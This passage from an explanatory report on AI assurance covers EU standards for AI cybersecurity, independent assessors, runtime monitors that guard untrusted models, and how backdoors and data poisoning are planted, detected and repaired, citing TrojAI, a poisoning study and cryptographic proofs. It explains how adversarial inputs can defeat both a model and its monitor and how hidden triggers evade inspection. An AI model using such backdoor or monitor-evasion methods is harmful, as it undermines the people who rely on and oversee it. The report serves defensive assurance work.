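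4. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five kinds of problem named in Article 15.
5. Test the system, including with attacks and red teams.
6. Document all of this.

The steps resemble the asset table for the sign reader, and the clause on attack testing covers what the attacker knows. This could give regulators much of the comparability they want. However, the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, too short to set separate pass marks for face recognisers, hiring tools and cancer screening. The final standard will probably let the provider set them. The standard also leaves conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the servers, to other standards.

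Standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a separate standard for each began on 4 August 2026. An earlier project, which DIN dates to May 2025, had covered both subjects together.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the start of the cybersecurity project to November 2024. CEN-CENELEC plan to publish that standard in January 2027, about 26 months later. At the same pace, the robustness standard would appear in October 2028, after both dates on which Article 15 begins to apply. It may appear sooner, since its writers can build on the earlier joint project.

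The standards bodies have also shortened their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which a draft that gets a positive response at the comment stage skips the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out, and it would help an assessor to ask about those weaknesses.

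### How the main instruments compare

Most of the other instruments are voluntary. ISO/PAS 8800 is the car industry's specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It has a clause on assurance arguments, so it suits an assurance case better than most. It covers safety, so a team would still need something like PAS 11281 to account for attackers.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, shows that by July 2026 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had published standards in the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. They were still developing ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs.

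The European telecommunications standards body ETSI publishes EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no legal presumption of conformity with the Act. The UK NCSC's principles are less prescriptive. NCSC developed them by having a red team work through a generic machine-learning project, and says they are neither a checklist nor a framework for grading a system. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is broader than either and helps an organisation govern, map, measure and manage its risks from AI.

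The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The British Ministry of Defence has JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems.

| Instrument | Date and status | Binding? | Properties covered | Argument or controls? | Numerical threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
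| AI Act, Article 15 | In law since 2024; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Outcomes to achieve | No |
| prEN 18282 | Draft of May 2026 | Voluntary | Cybersecurity specific to AI | Measures, tests and documents | Probably left to the provider |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Voluntary | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Argument | No |
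| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development in July 2026 | Voluntary once published | Functional safety | Open until publication | Open until publication |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Series with published parts | Voluntary | Robustness of neural networks | Methods of assessment | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published at the end of 2025 | Voluntary | Security | Controls | No |
| NIST framework | First edition, January 2023 | Voluntary | The full range of trustworthiness | Outcomes for the organisation | No |
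| NCSC principles | First edition, August 2022 | Voluntary | Security | Goals and advice | No |
| EASA proposal | Proposed November 2025 | Proposal only | Safety, human factors, ethics | Objectives and ways to meet them | None for models in general |
| JSP 936 | Part 1, November 2024 | Within UK defence | Safety, security, reliability, ethics | Duties of governance and assurance; separate defence rules require a safety case | No |
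| Directive 3000.09 | Reissued January 2023 | Within the US department | Safety, reliability, resistance to tampering | Testing and senior review | No |

None of the published laws and standards sets a general pass mark for a trained model. Aviation comes closest. Under existing guidance for large aircraft, the chance of a catastrophic failure should be less than about one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/*n* rule, a team that relied on testing alone would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure to show this. Aircraft makers therefore rely heavily on redundancy and on analysis of the whole design. A similar figure for a model would be useless to an assessor who had only test results.

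There are good reasons to leave pass marks out. A level of error that is acceptable in a hiring tool with careful human review may be intolerable in a device that doses a drug. A fixed attack test also becomes a target for developers, as happened with AutoAttack. But a standard can make results easier to compare without setting a universal pass mark. It could require every tester to have full knowledge of the component, spend at least a stated amount of effort, and report the worst result. The hospitals in the earlier example could then compare the five models and choose their own limits.

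### Who checks

Under the AI Act, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The provider of a biometric system can do this only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to carry out such checks. Companies that sell face recognition may have to do so if the robustness standard is late and the Commission offers no substitute. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the existing checks for that product.

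Public authorities can also investigate systems already on the market. Cuatrecasas reports that the EU's AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. These powers matter most after something has gone wrong, so a buyer who wants independent evidence beforehand usually has to find an assessor.

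Britain has tried to build a market of independent AI assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thinks that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Independent firms make up only a small part of the market, since developers and users can also assess their own systems. The roadmap's measures include work on a code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors.

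The measures also include an £11 million fund for new assurance technology, but certification of assessors was still under discussion more than a year later. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the government's AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that assess critical systems. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify the firms that meet them. The institute is currently a security research body, so it would need a wider remit.

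Certification would help buyers find competent assessors, but assessors also need access to the models. The institute has no legal power to make companies share theirs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the White House asked leading AI companies in September 2026 to hold back new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access resumed only after 17 days. A private firm has even less leverage, but buyers can reduce the problem by writing the assessor's access to the model, code and test records into the purchase contract.

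Independent assessors can also see details that a supplier shouldn't publish. The NCSC warns that information about a model's performance, design and training data can help an attacker. For example, if the supplier built its component on a publicly available model, an attacker who knows which model can develop attacks on it and then use them on the component. An assessor bound by confidentiality can examine the full assurance case and give the buyer a verdict without revealing those details.

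Buyers should check what an assessor's certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, but those certificates cover the supplier's organisation. A hospital cannot learn from one whether anyone tried to fool the cancer-screening model it is buying.

### Compliance without security

Many engineers object that a company can meet every requirement and still sell an insecure component. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, shows how this could happen. It suggests demonstrating compliance partly through yes-or-no checks, such as whether someone has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A company could answer "yes" to that check by filing a report that testers wearing patterned glasses fooled its face recogniser in 60 out of 100 attempts.

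Such checks are still useful for catching companies that have done no testing. Detailed lists of controls go further but have a similar weakness. A company can install a filter against evasion attacks, tick the control and never find out that an adaptive attack gets past it. A list also reflects the attacks its writers knew about, and European standards take years to write.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that the law or standard should require an argument along with the controls. The face recogniser's developers would then have to explain how 60 successes in 100 support the claim that it resists attack, which they could not do. The draft cybersecurity standard already lets a provider use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable, but the provider must justify it in the technical documentation. The usual technique may also be inadequate for a particular component,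 so there is no obvious reason to require a justification only for alternatives.

Requiring an argument would partly bring back the problem regulators wanted to solve, because every supplier would again write something different. The best compromise is for the standard to set the test conditions and the argument to explain why the results are good enough for the intended use. This works only if the assessor understands the attacks and has the authority to reject a weak argument.

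A team can apply the same principle without waiting for the standards. In its assurance case, "the component complies with prEN 18282" should be a separate claim from "an attacker with a week and £500 can make the car misread at most 2 signs in 100". Compliance is good evidence that the team has considered the attacks the standard covers, but the second claim still needs the results of an attack test.

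## Limiting how much the system depends on the component

An outside team might find stickers that make every available sign reader misread far more than 2 signs in 100. The engineers can keep improving the model, or they can change the car so that a misread sign does less harm. Suppose the car also has a map of speed limits and obeys the lower of the map's limit and the camera's. An attacker who makes the camera read 40 as 70 then gains nothing where the mapped limit is 40. The attack still works on a temporary 40 sign at roadworks where the mapped limit is 70, so against this attack the assurance case needs a strong claim about the sign reader only for temporary signs.

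Dependability engineers would design systems this way wherever they can. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, which they updated in June 2025, argue for it in four steps:

1. When a failure could be very serious, testing alone cannot give enough confidence.
2. Engineers therefore need to understand how each critical part works and why it behaves as it does.
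3. Nobody understands a trained model in this way, because its developers arrive at it by experiment on a limited set of examples, and its workings are opaque.
4. The system should therefore trust the model as little as possible, and simpler parts should guard it.

The 3/*n* rule supports the first step. If the guard is ordinary code, the evidence that its code is correct still holds after the team retrains the model, but the team has to check whether the new model fails in ways that the guard misses.

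Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted black box and put their effort into using it safely. Others hold that the component itself must be made trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby say this is intrinsically difficult and typically provides little credible assurance.

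### The model proposes and a monitor checks

A drone that must stay inside a fixed boundary shows how this works (the numbers are invented):

1. The model proposes a movement, such as "continue north at 20 metres a second".
2. A monitor written in ordinary code takes the drone's position and speed from satellite navigation. It works out whether the drone could still stop before the boundary.
3. If it could, the drone carries out the movement. Otherwise, a fallback takes over, which is also ordinary code and makes the drone brake and hover.

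If the drone is flying at 20 metres a second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 4 metres a second every second, it travels 10 metres before braking and 50 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore step in at least 60 metres from the boundary, plus an allowance for navigation error. The claim that the drone stays inside the boundary depends on the monitor, the navigation signal, the brakes and the fallback, but not on the model. An attacker who controls the model completely therefore can't fly the drone out, though one who fakes the navigation signal might be able to.

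In *Models Are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast an aircraft of this kind with a self-driving car. A car's stopping distance is just as easy to calculate, but the monitor also has to locate pedestrians, and it will probably need another trained model to do that. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that an autonomous vehicle needs an accurate representation of its world, and that nobody can assure the accuracy of one built by a learned perception system.

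### An argument for a monitor and a sensor

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates at Adelard, a London consultancy, for Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory. The template for a monitor has three main claims: the sensor, which contains the trained model, performs as required; the guards detect when the system is about to leave its safe region; and the recovery action brings it back. A further claim has to justify concluding from these three that the whole system is safe, and most of the difficulty is in justifying that conclusion.

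The template divides the guards into three types:

| Guard | What it watches | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions differ from those the model can handle | A light sensor that detects when it is too dark to fly | A sticker on a sign in good light |
| Health | Whether the model's answer is stable | Code that slightly changes the most influential parts of an image and counts how often the answer stays the same | An unfamiliar object that the model gets wrong every time |
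| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within set limits | A rule that caps the car's speed in bad weather | A wrong output within the limits |

Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards, because the guards need more assurance than the sensor does and a trained guard might be impossible to verify. They also warn that a guard can be too sensitive. An attacker could then force the system into its fallback by choosing inputs that lower the model's confidence. Stopping can also be unsafe, as in the junction case recorded in the golf cart's hazard log.

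The sensor still needs its own argument. The second template sets aside conventional matters, such as whether the hardware works in the cold, and supports the learned function with two kinds of evidence. Evidence from development, such as the quality of the data and the training process, gives an initial degree of belief in the sensor. Trials in simulation and on the road then raise or lower that belief. AMLAS covers much of the same evidence. Even with a monitor, the case needs evidence about the model, though it has less to prove.

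In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues thought only modest claims were feasible. For a traffic-light detector that also used satellite positioning and a map, and that found every light in its test, they suggest claiming that it finds 95% of the lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60% confidence. About 18 successes in a row would support that claim. They leave the attacker out of the monitor template and refer readers to PAS 11281, so a team using the template would have to add its own threat model.

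### When the model and the monitor fail together

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 demands and its monitor misses one failure in 100. Unsafe outputs then occur once in 100,000 demands:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This is right only if the monitor misses one in 100 of the model's actual failures. To show this by the 3/*n* rule, the team would need to see the monitor catch about 300 real failures in a row, which would take about 300,000 demands on the model. Most teams will test the monitor on simulated faults and assume that the model's own failures are no harder to catch.

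That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose fog makes up 1% of demands but causes half of the model's failures, and the monitor misses half of all faults in fog and 0.5% of the rest. If the team spreads its simulated faults evenly over all demands, the monitor misses about 1% of them, as claimed. But it misses about 25% of the model's real failures, because half of those happen in fog. Unsafe outputs then occur about once in 4,000 demands. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the two failure rates.

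An attacker can raise the rate of unsafe outputs far more than fog can. If one altered input defeats both the model and the monitor half the time, then half of all attacked demands end in an unsafe output, which is 50,000 times the calculated rate. Even if only one demand in 50,000 is an attack, the overall rate of unsafe outputs doubles.

If the monitor is also a trained model, one input may well defeat both the component and the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that the same altered input can fool different classifiers. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), used this to attack models they couldn't inspect. They sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon, trained a substitute on its answers, and altered images to fool the substitute. Amazon's classifier misread 96% of the altered images, and one hosted by Google misread 89%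 in a similar attack. These systems read handwritten digits, so the rates are weak evidence about a modern car. But an assessor should not treat a second model as an independent check merely because someone else trained it.

The same caution applies to accidents. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of two detectors with different cameras, each of which misses 15% of vehicles. If their failures are independent, both miss a vehicle about 2% of the time. If they miss the same vehicles, both fail 15% of the time. The team can claim only the 15% figure until it has evidence about how the failures are related.

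Voting among sensors has the same weakness. The templates include a calculation in which five independent sensors each find 90% of objects and a majority vote finds 99.1%. Suppose 5% of objects are of a type missing from all the training data, so every sensor misses them. Each sensor can still find 90% overall, but the majority vote finds only about 95%.

A team can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor a different kind of input. A sticker on a sign can fool a camera without changing the distance a lidar measures, though the lidar can't read the sign. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest running the monitor on a separate computer. Failing that, the team can accept some dependence and allow for it in the calculation. As with layers of guardrails, testers should attack the model and the monitor together.

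### Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the system runs

A monitor may be unable to tell whether an answer is wrong but able to tell that the model is working in conditions where it often goes wrong. One method is to train the model to report a confidence, *c*, along with its prediction, *P*. During training, the developers score the model on a blend of its prediction and the true answer, *T*:

*cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*

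A low *c* moves the blend towards the true answer and so reduces the error, but the developers also penalise low confidence. The model therefore does best by reporting low confidence only when it is likely to be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that *c* is not a probability. The team has to find a safe threshold by testing, and again whenever the model changes.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, add measurements of the surroundings. Their example is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out and brakes if its object detector finds something in the way. The method has four steps:

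1. Engineers start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace the conditions that could contribute to it, including rain, fog, poor light and speed.
2. They set measurable limits for each condition, then use results from a simulator to refine them.
3. They build a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It combines the conditions with the quality of the data and tests and with the model's own uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, they run the model several times with parts of it randomly switched off and see how much the answers vary.
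4. As the car drives, it feeds its current measurements into the network, which returns an updated confidence score.

This is better than a fixed list of permitted conditions because the car can respond to combinations of them, such as light rain that may be acceptable at walking pace but not at 40 km/h. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the method in the CARLA driving simulator as a proof of concept. They don't report how many detector failures it caught or how often it raised false alarms, so an assessor couldn't yet give it credit in a failure calculation.

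The refined limits also need checking. Under certain light and visibility conditions, one published rule puts the car outside its operating domain above about 44 km/h. Another puts it inside above about 57 km/h if the rain is below a set level. A car doing 60 km/h in dry weather is therefore both outside and inside the domain. The simulator data may explain the conflict, but an engineer would reject the implication that a parking car becomes safer for pedestrians by speeding up. The probabilities in the network initially come from experts, so they need the same scrutiny.

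An attacker can avoid most of these checks. Stickers don't change the weather or the speed, so only the model's uncertainty could reveal them. But an attacker who knows the model can look for stickers that cause wrong outputs with high confidence.

### Can a simple monitor recognise a wrong answer?

The two views disagree most where checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that ordinary software can check the answers to some tasks that only AI can solve. For other tasks, a simple check lets through many of the errors that matter:

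| The model's output | A simple check | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| A drone's next movement | The drone can still stop before the boundary | A collision inside the boundary |
| A delivery timetable | No van is overloaded and no driver exceeds the legal hours | A wasteful route |
| A drug dose | The dose is below a fixed maximum | A dose that is wrong for this patient |
| A speed limit | The number is a limit that exists | 70 where the sign says 40 |
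| A summary of a patient's record | Every drug it names appears in the record | A summary that omits an allergy |

The check on the timetable works well because the errors it misses do little harm. But a similar check on the summary is nearly useless for safety, since it can miss the omission of a drug allergy, and a doctor who relies on the summary may then prescribe that drug. To detect the omission, the monitor would have to be able to write the summary itself.

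Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correctness is hard even to specify for much of what language models do. They suggest running several copies of a model on slightly different inputs, which can reveal bias. For example, a hiring tool should give the same score to two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Ordinary code can check this without a correct score to compare against. But the check won't detect a mistake that affects both applications equally.

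They also expect many monitors to use AI, and want these monitors to be different from the models they check and demonstrably more reliable. This weakens their case against the rival view, because the only evidence a team can offer for a trained monitor's reliability is of the kinds they consider inadequate for the original model. They can reply that the monitor's task is narrower, since deciding whether anything solid is in the car's path is easier than identifying every object in view, and some false alarms are acceptable. This reply is reasonable for a car but much weaker for a medical summary.

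Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems whose guards need AI to perceive their surroundings require both approaches. A team should therefore use simple monitors wherever they can recognise the dangerous errors, and spend its testing budget on the claims that still depend on the model.

Even when no monitor can judge a model's answer, ordinary code can limit the actions that follow from it. Suppose a language model handles complaints and can offer refunds. If the payment code allows at most £50 per refund and 100 refunds a day, an attacker can take no more than £5,000 a day through refunds, whatever prompt they use. Such limits do not protect a patient who follows wrong advice about a drug, because the harm comes from the advice itself. Unless a qualified person checks that advice, the assurance case needs strong evidence about the model, and a team without that evidence should not deploy the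 system for that use.

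## Can hidden tampering with data or models be ruled out?

When a system has to depend on its model, the assurance case also needs evidence that nobody tampered with the model before it went into use. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in the sign reader, so that it reads every speed limit as 70 when the sign has a small yellow square in its corner. None of the 10,000 photographs of clean signs shows a yellow square, so the sign reader passes its test. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, explains that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would disturb the model's usual behaviour and make people suspicious.

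Ordinary robustness tests are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger, such as a yellow square on a sign. Tests with fog don't include the square, and a certificate for faint changes to the pixels doesn't cover it. Testers also can't try every possible trigger. If the trigger for a language model is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying a million a second would take about four years.

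The five views answer this question differently. Neither a hazard analysis nor a measured failure rate shows whether the model has a backdoor, and dependability engineers would rather build a car that stays safe even if the model has one. Security researchers inspect the finished model for backdoors, but cryptographers have proved that inspection can't guarantee in general that a model has none. Auditors want records of where the model's data, code and weights (the numbers learned in training) came from.

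### Inspecting the finished model

IARPA set up a programme called TrojAI to develop software that detects backdoors before anyone deploys a model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe 24 rounds of detection tests. Each round had three main steps:

1. NIST and its partners prepared a collection of models, some clean and some with backdoors.
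2. They published part of the collection, and research teams used it to build detectors. One published set had 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors.
3. The teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet.

The teams relied mainly on two methods. In weight analysis, a detector looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. This is fast but works less well on large models. In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a pattern that would make the model misbehave. If adding one tiny patch to almost any photograph makes a sign reader output "70", the patch may be a trigger. Trigger inversion takes much more computing and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

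The main score was the probability that a detector would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are some of the best results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion:

| Round | Type of model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.92 |
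| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Street-sign classifiers | 0.86 |
| February 2024 | Classifiers of network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models offers limited reassurance because every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the score fell to about chance in the worst case. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier question-answering round, weaker triggers usually made little difference. Weaker triggers still matter, though, because an attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable one.

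The programme's language models were also small by current standards, and its testers added the backdoors by fine-tuning existing models. The results are therefore weaker evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or about backdoors introduced during the original training.

Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, and one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor. A flagged model still has less than a 1% chance of having a backdoor. For a model that passes, the chance falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000. A pass is useful evidence that a careless attacker hasn't tampered with the model, but a careful attacker can run the published detectors first and release only a model that passes.

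Some false alarms reveal a real weakness. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit these shortcuts much like a planted trigger. An assessor should therefore ask for a repair even if nobody tampered with the model.

Repair is harder than detection. One method for image classifiers cut the triggers' success rate to 7% and kept 96% accuracy on clean images. In a snapshot of the results for language models, the entry with the best overall score left triggers working about 66% of the time. Another entry got this down to about 40%, but its models scored only 25% on a four-option multiple-choice exam, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. If a team finds a backdoor and has a trustworthy earlier version, going back to it is safer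 than repairing the model.

### Controlling where the parts come from

Instead of searching the finished model, a team can control what goes into it. An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the parts of a model, and a provenance record describes where each part came from and who has handled it. The sign reader's inventory might look like this:

| Part | What the team records | What remains uncertain |
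|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model from another company | Publisher, version, fingerprint and signature | What data the publisher used, and who could change it |
| Photographs and labels | Who supplied them and who could edit them | Whether a trusted contributor poisoned some of them |
| Training code and random numbers | Versions, approvals and the source of the random numbers | Whether the people who approved a change were honest |
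| Finished model | Fingerprints before and after quantisation, with the tests on each version | Behaviour that no test triggered |

A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file will in practice change the code, so the team can check that the model in the car is the one it tested. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and re-uploads it under a similar name. Checking the signature against the real publisher's key would expose the switch. But if the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature.

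If a supplier discovers that someone poisoned a dataset, the team can also check the inventory to see which of its models used that dataset.

Records are only as trustworthy as the people and computers that produce them. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code. They also describe flaws that researchers from the security company Wiz found in services run by SAP and Hugging Face, which gave access to other customers' private models or related files. An attacker with such access might be able to change a model before its owner signs it. The case therefore needs evidence about who could write to the data and the training computers, and whether a second person had to approve changes.

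### How little poisoned data is enough

Large language models learn from more text than anyone can read, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint test of this assumption by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

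Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained each combination three times. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger.

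The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models, with 13 billion parameters, were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, which switched its language from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

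The number 250 comes from this study's experiments and is not a safe limit for other models. The backdoors planted during the original training caused simple behaviour that was easy to measure, and more complex behaviour might need more documents. The largest models tested were far smaller than today's leading ones. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers carry out before release. They cite earlier experiments in which some backdoors did.

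Even so, a claim such as "at least 99.99% of the training text is clean" gives an assessor very little assurance. Suppose 250 of a developer's 100 million documents are poisoned. If reviewers read 10,000 at random, they have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. By the 3/*n* rule, they would have to read about 1.2 million for a 95% chance, and they would still need to recognise the poisoned document when they saw it.

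A team with 20,000 photographs of road signs is in a better position, because people can look at all of them. This should catch crude tampering, such as a 40 sign labelled as 70. But Reese and colleagues describe attacks on image classifiers in which no single training example looks suspicious, so even a complete review can't prove that nobody has tampered with the photographs or their labels.

### What cryptographers have proved

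Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants a secret way, called a backdoor, to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in two situations the bank may be unable to discover the backdoor.

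If the bank can only send queries to the model, the result applies to every type of model. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. The company can then deliver a backdoored version of the model, and the bank can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. An input that triggers the backdoor resembles a signed message, which the company can produce with its secret key but anyone else would have to forge.

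For the case where the bank can examine the whole model and its training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result only for two simple types of model, one that uses random Fourier features and a neural network with a single hidden layer. In this case, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The proof for the neural network assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a faint pattern hidden in random data. Most cryptographers find such assumptions plausible, but nobody has proved them.

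If the assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can catch every backdoor in every type of model. TrojAI's detectors still found many backdoors. The second proof doesn't cover the deep networks in cars or large language models, so thorough inspection might still work on them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the problem extends to robustness. Their method could produce a model that looks identical to a robust one, but for which every input has a small change that causes an error. An efficient verification tool couldn't certify the robust model without wrongly certifying the backdoored one, so such a tool could be sound only if it certified neither.

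They consider three ways to remove the danger without finding the backdoor, and each has a serious limitation:

- **Further training.** The bank could train the model a little more, but backdoors that work like signatures can be made to survive this.
- **Added noise.** The bank could add random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing. It would need to know how large the attacker's changes could be, and a company that knew about the noise could plan around it.
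- **Proof of correct training.** The company could prove that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers it didn't choose. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the approach is much harder to use if the bank is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the procedure.

An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule enters training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. If training on those examples can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

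The defender needs the model's weights and enough examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators may have collected such examples and want to block new triggers. It doesn't help a team discover that an apparently normal model has a backdoor. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers or writes directly to the weights.

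### What each owner can claim

An owner may train a model in-house, download one, or send queries to one that a supplier hosts. The table shows where the evidence for each integrity claim has to come from:

| Claim | Trained in-house | Downloaded | Hosted by a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the one that passed the tests | Owner's fingerprint | Owner's fingerprint | Supplier's word |
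| Nobody has changed the model since its release | Owner's records | Publisher's signature, which the owner can check | Supplier's word |
| The records cover all the training data | Owner's records | Publisher's word | Supplier's word |
| Training followed the approved procedure | Owner's logs and approvals | Publisher's word | Supplier's word |
| Known detectors find no backdoor in the weights | Owner's test | Owner's test | Supplier's or assessor's report |

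Many models that teams describe as trained in-house start from a downloaded model, like the stop-sign detector that began as a model for trucks. Reese and colleagues cite early work in which backdoors in image classifiers survived this kind of retraining. The owner can vouch for the new data but still relies on the publisher for claims about the original model.

A supplier's assurances are better evidence when someone can check them. The owner can ask for the inventory, the access records and the detectors' results, and an independent assessor can compare them with the supplier's systems. For a hosted model, the contract should also fix the version and require notice before any change. Otherwise, the owner's tests may apply to a model no longer in use.

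For a model trained entirely in-house, the strongest reasonable claim is that the developer knows the source of all the data and code, no single employee could change either unnoticed, and a detector that caught 90% of the backdoors in comparable models found none in this one. To support the 90% figure, an outside team could prepare backdoored test models, as NIST did for TrojAI. The claim does not rule out tampering by employees who work together, poisoned data that looks normal, or backdoors unlike those in the test models.

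The owner of a downloaded model can claim that the file is the one the named publisher signed and that the same detector found no backdoor in it. The claim that the publisher's data and training were free of tampering is separate, and the assurance case should label it as resting on the publisher's word unless an assessor has checked it.

The owner of a hosted model can claim only that the supplier has promised to control its data, training and model versions, and that the owner's queries revealed no backdoor. Those queries are weak evidence, because the first result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any model the owner can't examine. If a hidden trigger could cause serious harm, the owner should assume that one exists and show that the rest of the system would contain the harm, as the cap on refunds does for the complaints system.

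## Weighing security and other properties against performance

Making a component more secure can reduce its performance. The TrojAI repair, for example, lowered language models' exam scores to the level of random guessing, so a team that used it could not claim that its model was both secure and useful.

Bosch and colleagues observe that laws, standards and research papers usually present the properties of trustworthy AI as a set that a system should have all at once. They find little in this literature to help a team that can achieve each property only in part. An assurance case can't avoid this problem, because its claims about accuracy, security and privacy must all be true of the same model.

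### The argument that accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Suppose, for example, that a classifier has to tell a 40 road sign from a 70. It has one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 faint clues, each right only about 51% of the time, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker can shift every clue slightly, too little to reverse the strong clue but enough to make the average of the faint clues indicate the wrong sign.

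A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered signs then does very badly under attack:

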